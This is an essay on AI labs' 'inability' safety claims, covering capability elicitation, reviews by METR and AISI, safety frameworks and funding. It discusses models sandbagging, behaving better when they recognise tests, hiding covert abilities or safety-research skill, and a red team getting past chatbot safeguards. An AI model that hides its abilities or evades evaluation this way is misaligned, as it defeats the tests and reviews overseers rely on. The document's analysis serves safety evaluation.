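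The estimates compare how quickly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen recently with how quickly they rose before. If the earlier rate were 12 points a year (an invented figure), scores would rise by 22.6 points in a year at 1.88 times that rate and by 24 points at twice that rate. After six months, the gap would be only 0.7 points, which one unusually strong or weak model could hide. The choice of models also affects the estimates. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

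Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises other limits that METR acknowledges. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress beyond the current estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, since faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

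The measure also lags, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. A ratio below two therefore shows that AI had not doubled the pace of progress in the period measured, but current models might still do so once staff learn to use them better. Anthropic admitted in its stock market prospectus on 2 November that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration until afterwards.

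On that date the company still said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the amendment, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

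thezvi argues that the model should have counted. When Anthropic re-estimated the speed-up 100 times to see how much the figure varied, 32 of the estimates were 2x or more, and a company that gets such a result can't rule out a doubling. Zinner's objection is that the company's forecasts are mostly private, so outsiders can't judge the basis of the new finding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, had defended the redactions in METR's assessment on the grounds that they kept other developers from learning how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

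OpenAI rates each model separately. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released outside the company that met this threshold.

### From evidence of danger to failure to exclude it

The companies that released Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex added safeguards because tests no longer showed that the models were safe, whereas a simple threshold policy calls for safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous. This was a sensible response to weak tests. Evaluators argued for years about how much a chatbot helps a novice, and a company that waited for proof of danger would have released several more models before getting it.

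But Anthropic applied "cannot rule out" strictly to Opus 4 and has applied it less strictly since. For CB-2, it accepted its own best judgement despite some uncertainty. For AI research, it accepted a central estimate just under the threshold, although about a third of its re-estimates were above it. Under the Opus 4 standard, the Mythos 5.2 card could hardly have stated that the model was below the acceleration threshold.

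Companies may find it easier to admit doubt when the next set of safeguards is ready. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections prepared in May 2025 and said it wanted practice in using them. Higher thresholds require more demanding protections, so admitting doubt there would burden the company more. None of the documents gives this as a reason, but outsiders should be more sceptical of an inability claim if giving it up would place a heavy burden on the company.

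Anthropic has also changed its thresholds, and its August 2026 Risk Report lists new ones for automated AI research and novel weapons. The new thresholds may be better, but "not reached" in one year may not mean the same thing as "not reached" in the next. In February of that year, thezvi supported releasing Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and could not be relied on to reach the right answer for Opus 5.

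### Shlegeris's prediction

Shlegeris was largely right about the timing. Within a few months of his prediction, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped claiming that their best models could not help novices with biological weapons. OpenAI stopped claiming that its models had not reached its first hacking threshold in February 2026, about a year after he spoke.

Chan also correctly predicted the argument that would replace inability, which he described as "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard." Anthropic now relies on this argument to sell its most capable model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic can't argue that Fable is safe because it lacks an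 ability that Mythos has, so the case for releasing it has to be a control argument.

The prediction was less accurate about why developers would give up these claims. *Transformer* expected them to do so because their models would be able to do dangerous things. In the first year, they did so mainly because their tests could no longer rule this out. Strong evidence of dangerous abilities came later, and it was much clearer for hacking than for biology.

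Developers continue to make inability claims at the higher thresholds. Anthropic still claims that its models can't replace the rare experts behind new biological weapons, run advanced cyber operations entirely alone, or take over all of its research. METR supports the last claim for Mythos 5.2, but says only that the model is "unlikely" to be able to do this. Before the release, Anthropic told METR that the model had solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work.

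Developers also still make these claims about weaker models, often by comparing them with stronger ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, relies partly on the model not advancing the company's frontier. This argument requires less testing, because testers need only show that a new model is less capable than one they have already studied. It fails if they misjudged the stronger model, or if that model was safe only because of safeguards that the weaker one lacks. OpenAI made a direct inability claim about a smaller model when it said its fine-tuned gpt-oss model stayed below the High threshold, weeks after ChatGPT agent had crossed it.

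Anthropic still relies on the argument that its models lack strong covert abilities. thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert abilities than its predecessors, though Anthropic does not consider them strong enough to invalidate the argument. The company assesses each new model by how it differs from the last. thezvi worries that this makes it easy to dismiss each small change and keep using an argument after it has stopped being credible.

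## How reviewers judge an inability claim

Developers decide for themselves whether to keep or drop an inability claim. How much others should trust that decision depends on who checked it and how much of the evidence the developer let them see.

### Who reviews, and how much they see

Most of the checking happens inside the companies. Business Standard reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still ran much of their safety testing themselves in November 2026. At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees can read the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. These readers know the model better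 than any outsider, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

AISI tests models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's scores. It sometimes tests successive versions of a model, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. METR also runs tests, but its reviews of Anthropic's reports depend heavily on documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. For a review METR finished in spring 2026, Anthropic supplied an unpublished supplement with some of the evidence, and METR staff could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow redactions and not a veto.

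METR has also assessed risk without starting from a developer's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Critics such as thezvi work only from what the companies publish.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives outside reviewers better terms than METR had in the spring. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, they receive the report with almost no redactions, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions.

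A claim that a model is below that threshold therefore doesn't trigger a review. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of its overall pace of progress, but judged that its newest model had not. The rule refers to a model, so it is unclear whether that announcement triggers it.

The company can also seek a review voluntarily, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing it, can request one. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

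### What the rules demand of elicitation

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the company to use 1% of compute for elicitation and establish a sixfold buffer below each threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. It also admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. The new policy replaced the numbers with a requirement to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date, and that the science was not yet advanced enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

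Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to do four things before it could treat a thoroughly tested model as below a threshold:

- map the most likely and most serious ways the model could lead to harm
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score did not come from a flaw in the test
- show that researchers with enough resources to represent realistic attackers could not elicit useful results
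- forecast informally whether more training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of tests

For the third requirement, testers had to use a model without safety training and allow for scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. That minimum was low, since in the auditing game this kind of general training did not recover Oak's hidden hacking ability, but a single hacking demonstration did.

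Under the policy, Anthropic also had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Claude Opus 4 received stricter protections for this reason.

The February 2026 rewrite removed both the elicitation requirements and the default. In the July 2026 version, the word "elicitation" appears only in the change log. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report with its evidence and reasoning every three to six months, and put significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous. Anthropic decides when the threshold for AI research has been met. The company found lists of required controls too rigid, and now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make.

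Anthropic also weakened the consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Its current commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing, for example on whether Anthropic has a clear lead.

Since the rewrite, reviewers can examine a whole argument in a Risk Report, but they no longer have a rule to check it against. If they find that Anthropic tested a model without removing its refusals, they can call the argument weak, but they can't call the test a breach of policy, as they could have in 2025.

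OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. Under Google's framework, tests should be conservative where outsiders might put more effort into elicitation than Google does.

Laws increasingly rely on these company documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the EU code must give the EU AI Office, which oversees such models, a safety framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

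California's approach exposes companies that write precise elicitation rules to fines for breaking them, while companies with vague rules, or none, face little such risk. The EU's approach is less open to this problem because the criteria come from outside the company.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

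The study also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including comparing test results with thresholds | 21% | 54% |
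| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could do much better on governance by adopting each other's practices. They have fewer good practices to adopt on risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and turning that into thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This matters for an inability claim because a developer can hardly show that a model is safely below a threshold it has not defined.

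The scores measure whether a commitment exists on paper, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company with careful testers and a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that scoring involves judgement. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, so the company's score of 34% is for a version that no longer applies.

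### Looking for defeaters

Safety cases often have three layers, which are claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). To examine an argument, the reviewer takes each connection, assumes that the evidence is accurate, and asks how the claim could still be false. Each plausible answer is called a defeater.

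Google found that Gemini 3 Pro completed none of thirteen simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Even if that result is correct, the model might be able to help with part of an attack. It might have run out of tokens, lost information it needed because the scaffold discarded it, or recognised that it was being tested. The thirteen simulations might also all require a step that real attackers could skip.

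The developer can respond to each defeater by producing more evidence, narrowing the claim or admitting that some doubt remains. If reviewers worry that the token budget was too small, the developer can run the test again with ten times as many tokens. If they worry that the model could give partial help, the developer can claim only that the model can't carry out a complete attack alone, but must then explain why partial help isn't dangerous.

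A defeater matters only if it is plausible and large enough to close the gap between the measured score and the threshold. Reviewers can always invent more defeaters, so counting them is a poor way to judge a claim. Suppose a better scaffold might double the length of task a model can complete. That possibility defeats the claim if the model's measured task length is 60% of the dangerous level, but at 10% the reviewer can note the problem and move on.

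AISI helped write *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which sets out how to argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The paper judges the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but expects confidence in it to fall as test results approach a threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests represent the real danger, whether a system just below the line might already be unsafe, and whether the model is sandbagging. AISI would then want other arguments as well, such as safeguards against misuse. But it expects these to depend on inability too, since safeguards against human misuse are not enough if the model can intentionally cause harm by itself.

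### Questions to ask of a system card

Many defeaters recur from one model to the next, so a reviewer can start with a standard set of questions:

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and is it the one people will get? A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed an attack simulation that an earlier one had failed. Lee and colleagues add that a company building on another company's model may not learn when the model changes.
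2. Did the model still refuse? The developer should test a helpful-only model, report any remaining refusals, and show that removing them did not damage the model's other abilities.
3. What tools and budget did it have, and was the score still rising when the tokens ran out? The budget should at least match what the feared attacker could afford.
4. Did the testers fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself? Training it to stop refusing is not a substitute.
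5. Were the final tasks new? Testers should not have tuned the scaffold on them. The reviewer should also check that the set still contains tasks hard enough for the model to fail.
6. How did the developer look for sandbagging? A low score on dangerous tasks alone is a warning sign. If an AI model read the transcripts, the reviewer needs to know how often it agrees with human readers.
7. How far below the threshold is the result, and what result would have made the developer give up the claim? The developer should have answered the second part before running the test.
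8. When does the claim expire? It needs a date, along with events that would end it sooner, such as a much better public scaffold or the theft of the weights.

The reliability of AI readers matters more as companies automate their checks. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has warned that AI judges can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers and models from their own company. On an Anthropic benchmark for judging safety research proposals, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Finding an admission of sandbagging in a transcript is probably easier than judging research, but a reviewer would want to see a measured figure for how well AI readers do that task.

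If a question goes unanswered, the reviewer can't assume a high detection rate, though this doesn't show that the claim is false. Some questions matter more than others. The one about fine-tuning, for example, is critical for a model with public weights. For a small, weak model, a reviewer could accept the claim with half the list unanswered.

### The questions applied to Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was neither able nor close to being able to fully automate research in key fields, with AI research as the test case. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which it described in the model's system card. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.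 METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Question | Opus 4.6 and AI research |
|---|---|
| Version | The claim covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but not Mythos Preview |
| Refusals | Probably not a problem, since the survey concerned ordinary research work |
| Tools and budget | Employees had to imagine "modest" improvements |
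| Fine-tuning | The question named scaffolding and tools, not further training |
| New tasks | Few useful tests remained, because the model had saturated most of them |
| Sandbagging | An AI model checked 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests |
| Margin | Anywhere from a 0% to a 50% chance of meeting the threshold |
| Expiry | The question looked three months ahead |

Unlike a test, the survey could catch a model that holds back only when it recognises a test, because employees could notice its abilities in daily work. But employees can judge only what they have managed to get out of the model. METR doubted that people could estimate the most that could be elicited from a model they had not used much, and asked Anthropic to describe what access the participants had and for how long.

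The margin is the weakest entry because the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The results would have looked the same whether every participant privately put the chance at 40% or at 1%, and a 40% chance of crossing a threshold would not justify calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

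The answers were also less uniform than they appeared, because five of the 16 employees at first gave a less reassuring one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," and METR expected the company to correct the report.

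METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that made their answers more reassuring, those answers went uncorrected. Anthropic also stated in the title and opening lines that the survey would help rule the next safety level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see." METR thought this wording might have made the answers more reassuring, though it rated the problem as minor.

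METR also rated the sample size a minor issue. As a rough illustration, if one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random group of 15 would include none of them about 21% of the time.

Two of METR's objections did not depend on the quality of the survey. The first was that AI could be dangerous without fully automating research, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about whether inability to automate research fully was enough to call the risk low. The second was that Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without justifying this. METR thought the assumption was probably right but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in each field.

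### Right conclusions on weak evidence

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) said in May that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

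METR's March review of a different Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, reached a similar verdict. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible," but found several supporting claims weak. It worried that the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident that the risk was low because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

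The people deciding whether to release a model don't have that kind of evidence. METR began its official review of the research claim in March and published it in May, when the model had been in use for months and Anthropic had a more capable one. The absence of incidents is also stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Somebody would probably have noticed if Opus 4.6 had replaced a team of researchers, but a group using it to plan a biological attack would try to keep it secret and might need more than a few months.

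The two reviews therefore support the claim about Opus 4.6 but raise doubts about the method behind it. METR could check the conclusion because it had run its own tests. Most reviewers have only the developer's report, and they would have had to choose between rejecting a claim that was probably true and accepting one without adequate evidence. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem when it released Opus 4.6, reporting that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It responded by also publishing sabotage risk reports, so that its case no longer depended on the inability claim alone.

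A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much a review can depend on a rule's wording. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that Codex had not shown it. This was an inability claim, although nobody had presented it as a safety case.

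In July, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face attack had reportedly worked independently for days. Those were different models, so the attack doesn't prove OpenAI was wrong about Codex. But "had not demonstrated" is a much weaker claim than "cannot". A reviewer would have needed to know how hard OpenAI had tried to elicit long-range autonomy before accepting the weaker claim as a reason to leave out the safeguards.

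## Which research supports inability claims, and whether it is underfunded

Each premise of the standard inability argument depends on a different kind of research, and each still has a gap:

| Premise | Research that could establish it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The red team has found the routes to the harm | Threat modelling with specialists and government agencies | A way to tell that the list is complete |
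| A system that fails the proxy tasks cannot cause the harm | Proxy design and human trials | Trials large enough to detect moderate help |
| The system fails the tasks | Scaffolding and larger budgets | An agreed point at which to stop trying |
| It still fails after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on the dangerous task | Enough good examples to train on |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out ability | Sandbagging removal, checked on models with known hidden abilities | A detection rate for models that nobody designed to sandbag |
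| The system stays unable while people use it | Forecasting | A long record of forecasts checked against events |
| The system stays unable even if people modify it | Capability removal | A method that cheap fine-tuning can't undo |
| The red team is a match for users and for the AI system | Gap measurement | One procedure repeated over several generations of models |

More money would close some of these gaps faster than others. The laboratory trial with novices was too small, and a bigger one is mostly a matter of cost. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a trial needs about 860 people, split evenly, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. The actual trial had 153. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comprehensive studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what researchers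 can do. Evaluators have also paid less attention to chemical weapons than to biological ones.

No amount of funding can prove that a list of attacks is complete. One participant in the forum discussion *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* expects probabilistic predictions to be achievable, but not strict guarantees. Funders should therefore expect this research to make mistakes less likely, but not to eliminate them.

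### Staff and budgets

AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spent that over three years, its annual budget would rise by about 60%.

AISI's American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A House of Representatives committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

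METR is funded mainly by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens they provide. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a research organisation, to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. In November 2026, METR listed 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership.

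In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and cited quickly growing market demand for its safety research and evaluations. Apollo Research ran one pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators worked for four months, or two person-years if they were full-time.

An informal count in September 2025 found about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety at 68 organisations. About 100 of them were at the three groups classed under evaluations: 50 at AISI, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo. About 120 were at organisations classed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. These numbers are rough, partly because each organisation was given a single category. All of Anthropic's researchers were put under interpretability, so the company's own testers were not counted under evaluations.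 The count also probably missed many academics.

None of these figures shows how much money or time goes into elicitation. AISI gives seven examples of its research areas, and three of them (cyber misuse, autonomy and human influence) are directly about what models can do. The others include safeguards, control and alignment (the attempt to make models behave as their developers intend).

### Building tests and studying elicitation

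Even within capability testing, most of the visible effort goes into building and running tests. In August 2026, AISI's job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* described a team that continuously builds more realistic simulated networks and hacking exercises and tests models before release. AISI also studies elicitation, as its work on token budgets shows. Elicitation studies show how often a test setup would miss an ability in a model that had it, while a new test shows only whether a model can do a harder task in a given setup.

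Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, issued its grant calls in a similar order. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. Before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were released, testers at the British and American institutes ran some of the resulting benchmarks on them, including LAB-Bench and the hacking benchmark Cybench. A later call, open until April 2025, treated the science of evaluation as a separate area alongside new benchmarks and better access for outside testers. It offered grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, typically over six months to two years.

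The questions in that call are close to the ones that must be answered to support an inability claim. How quickly do returns diminish as testers put more work into scaffolds, fine-tuning and prompts? What improvement in these methods should make a developer retest an old model? Can supervised fine-tuning reliably correct under-elicitation and sandbagging? Open Philanthropy credited the last question to AISI, so the government's testers and the charity's staff had both identified the gap.

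New benchmarks support inability arguments less than their role in safety policies suggests. Open Philanthropy wanted tests so hard that a strong result would be compelling evidence of danger. Failing such a test is only weak evidence of inability, so these benchmarks are much more useful for withdrawing an inability claim than for making one.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. By the time of the later call, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that Open Philanthropy cited. Knowledge about elicitation probably lasts somewhat longer, because a method that recovers hidden abilities in one model can be tried on the next.

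Some of the missing knowledge would cost very little to collect. Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the way under-elicitation carries over into academic papers. Researchers who already run capability tests would not need a new grant to report which tools and reasoning settings they used.

### The case for spending more

Developers still rely on inability claims when deciding whether to release a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability and that improving them may be critical within several months. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concluded that tests couldn't rule out a given harmful capability.

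Better elicitation would matter more when more models are dangerous and when developers' safeguards depend on test results. Suppose that 100 models come up for release, that 30 of them have a dangerous capability, and that developers add safeguards only when a test reveals it. If better elicitation raises the detection rate from 60% to 80%, the number of dangerous models released without safeguards falls from 12 to six. If only five of the 100 models are dangerous, the number falls from two to one. Better elicitation changes nothing about the release if developers would add the safeguards anyway, as some did for biology in 2025.

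The dependence matters only when a model might well be dangerous and the developer would still release it on the basis of a low score. The clearest examples are the higher biological thresholds and open-weight models.

Another argument for more funding is that missed capabilities are hard to notice. Testers who miss one have nothing to report, and the low score looks the same as a correct one. Safeguard failures are easier to notice because outsiders can find and report them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and shared what it found.

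How long such a mistake goes unnoticed depends on who would discover it. OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025, but the problem became clear once large numbers of people were using the model. Security researchers also tend to find hacking skill that evaluations missed, because they look for it every day. A terrorist who found that a model could help with a pathogen would tell nobody. The argument is therefore much stronger for biology and chemistry than for hacking.

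Developers also gain little from finding dangerous capabilities, because a discovery may force them to delay a release or pay for new protections. Anthropic and OpenAI have behaved better than this incentive would predict, since both gave up inability claims before they had proof that their models were dangerous. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. But the same incentive affects details that outsiders rarely see, such as how many tokens a test allows. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework 75% for explaining how its elicitation effort would match attackers' resources, but they still wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers had and how much computing power it would spend on fine-tuning.

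Independent groups can supply the missing incentive, but they need funding. elizabethbarnes, METR's founder, says the organisation takes no payment from leading AI companies for its evaluations, yet has to compete with them for staff. AISI advertises salaries of between £65,000 and £145,000 for most recruits. An evaluator that sells its services will tend to work on what its customers want. Apollo's new product monitors AI agents at work, and *apollo update may 2026* (2026) lists the science of scheming, monitoring and governance as Apollo's priorities. METR has also widened its work from what agents can do to whether they take unintended actions, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

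That shift may mean that capability elicitation is losing specialists because nobody funds it, which would be a sign of underinvestment. Or the specialists may have concluded that models are now capable enough that how the models behave matters more. METR's and Apollo's own descriptions fit the second explanation better, although money could easily have influenced the choice.

Elicitation research may also help people get useful work out of capable models. Jang and colleagues point out that a model might hide its ability to do safety research or to monitor other systems, because developers could use that ability to detect the model's own misalignment. Redwood Research notes that its analysis of elicitation also applies to getting safety work from powerful agents.

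This benefit would outlast inability claims, which makes it the most durable of the arguments, but it is also the least tested. Most successful elicitation experiments used coding, multiple-choice questions or other work that researchers could score, whereas much safety research has no answer key. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum proposal, would use elicitation to measure and improve reasoning on questions without one, with philosophy as its main example. Research on weak supervision is therefore likely to help more with honest work than another study of hidden hacking ability.

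### The case against

The simplest objection is that inability claims are expiring, as several already have in biology and hacking. Models keep improving while the research is under way. If time horizons double every four months, they grow nearly threefold during a six-month grant and 64-fold during a two-year one. A two-year project to test whether current models are below a threshold could easily end after every leading model has crossed it.

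The objection holds for research tied to one threshold or model, but it is weaker against research on methods, because developers make new claims at higher thresholds and about smaller models. Open-weight developers add further claims, since their models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to an estimate in the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Control arguments also need elicitation, because a company that wants to show its monitoring would catch a harmful agent has to test the monitor against the most capable attack the agent could make.

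Developers already have commercial reasons to bring out what their models can do. One commenter on *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* argues that OpenAI's work on training its models dwarfed METR's elicitation, and cites the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code as evidence that commercial scaffolds are valuable. Another replies that the choice of scaffold probably doesn't matter much on benchmarks like SWE-bench.

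The argument that companies will fund elicitation anyway is mostly right for coding. A charity can't outspend them and doesn't need to, because thousands of customers test the companies' scaffolds every day. The argument is also fairly strong for AI research, which companies want to automate. But no customer pays for better instructions on growing a pathogen. Commercial work also aims to raise scores, while an inability claim requires an estimate of how much a test misses.

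Elicitation research can spread knowledge of how to draw dangerous capabilities out of models. The 2025 Singapore Consensus warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share." The forum discussion about Cursor describes a dilemma in which evaluators either miss important capabilities and create unwarranted confidence, or do elicitation work in public that makes everyone's models more capable.

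Most published methods give attackers little they didn't already have. Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds are standard techniques, and a study can report a detection rate without publishing the training data for a weapon. AISI's finding that larger token budgets help hacking agents is more useful to an attacker, though anyone with a budget could have found it by trying. The remaining risk is a reason to keep some results confidential, although other developers can't learn from results they never see. It is also a reason to fund the most sensitive work at government laboratories rather than through open grant calls. Running the tests is also dangerous, as AISI learned when its agents acted against real organisations, so part of any new money would have to go on containment.

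A harder objection is that the money may do more elsewhere. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth main area of research because prevention alone had proved insufficient. It recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, patching software faster and filtering training data. These measures can help even if testers have misjudged the model. DNA screening, for example, works against an attacker who uses any company's model or no model at all.

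British government spending already leans this way. The October package has £165 million for a national biosecurity initiative, compared with £120 million for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to rogue AI agents. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million in February 2026 and supported 60 research projects.

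Safeguards aren't a complete substitute, because a developer has to know roughly what a model can do to decide which ones it needs. But the 2026 Singapore Consensus also observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which strengthens the objection. Elicitation has the same problem of unused methods, since any developer could already fine-tune its models on the dangerous task. If companies don't apply what researchers already know, another paper will do less good than a rule requiring them to apply it and publish the results.

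Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Funding better elicitation of final models would not have helped in that case.

### Which assumptions favour each side

The balance differs from one kind of risk to another:

| Situation | Stronger case | Main reason |
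|---|---|---|
| Hacking by leading closed models | Against more funding | The models have shown the ability, so safeguards and patching matter more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | For | The evidence is ambiguous, and a mistake could stay hidden until an attack |
| Release of open weights | For | Nobody can recall the weights or add protections later |
| Automated AI research | Against | Companies already push their models hard at this work, and outsiders mainly lack access |
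| Covert abilities | For | Models may hold back, and the same methods could help to get honest work |

Beliefs about timelines can change these answers. Someone who expects leading models to cross the remaining thresholds within a year should put most new money into safeguards and resilience. Quick elicitation work would still be worth funding, such as running known methods on models about to be released and checking those methods against a positive control. A new two-year programme would finish too late to help with decisions about those models.

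If the remaining thresholds are three to ten years away, the case for more funding is much stronger. Developers would make many more release decisions based on inability claims, and a method that measures detection rates could improve all of them. Researchers would have time to run larger trials in biology, start comparable ones in chemistry, and repeat the same measurement of the elicitation gap over several generations of models.

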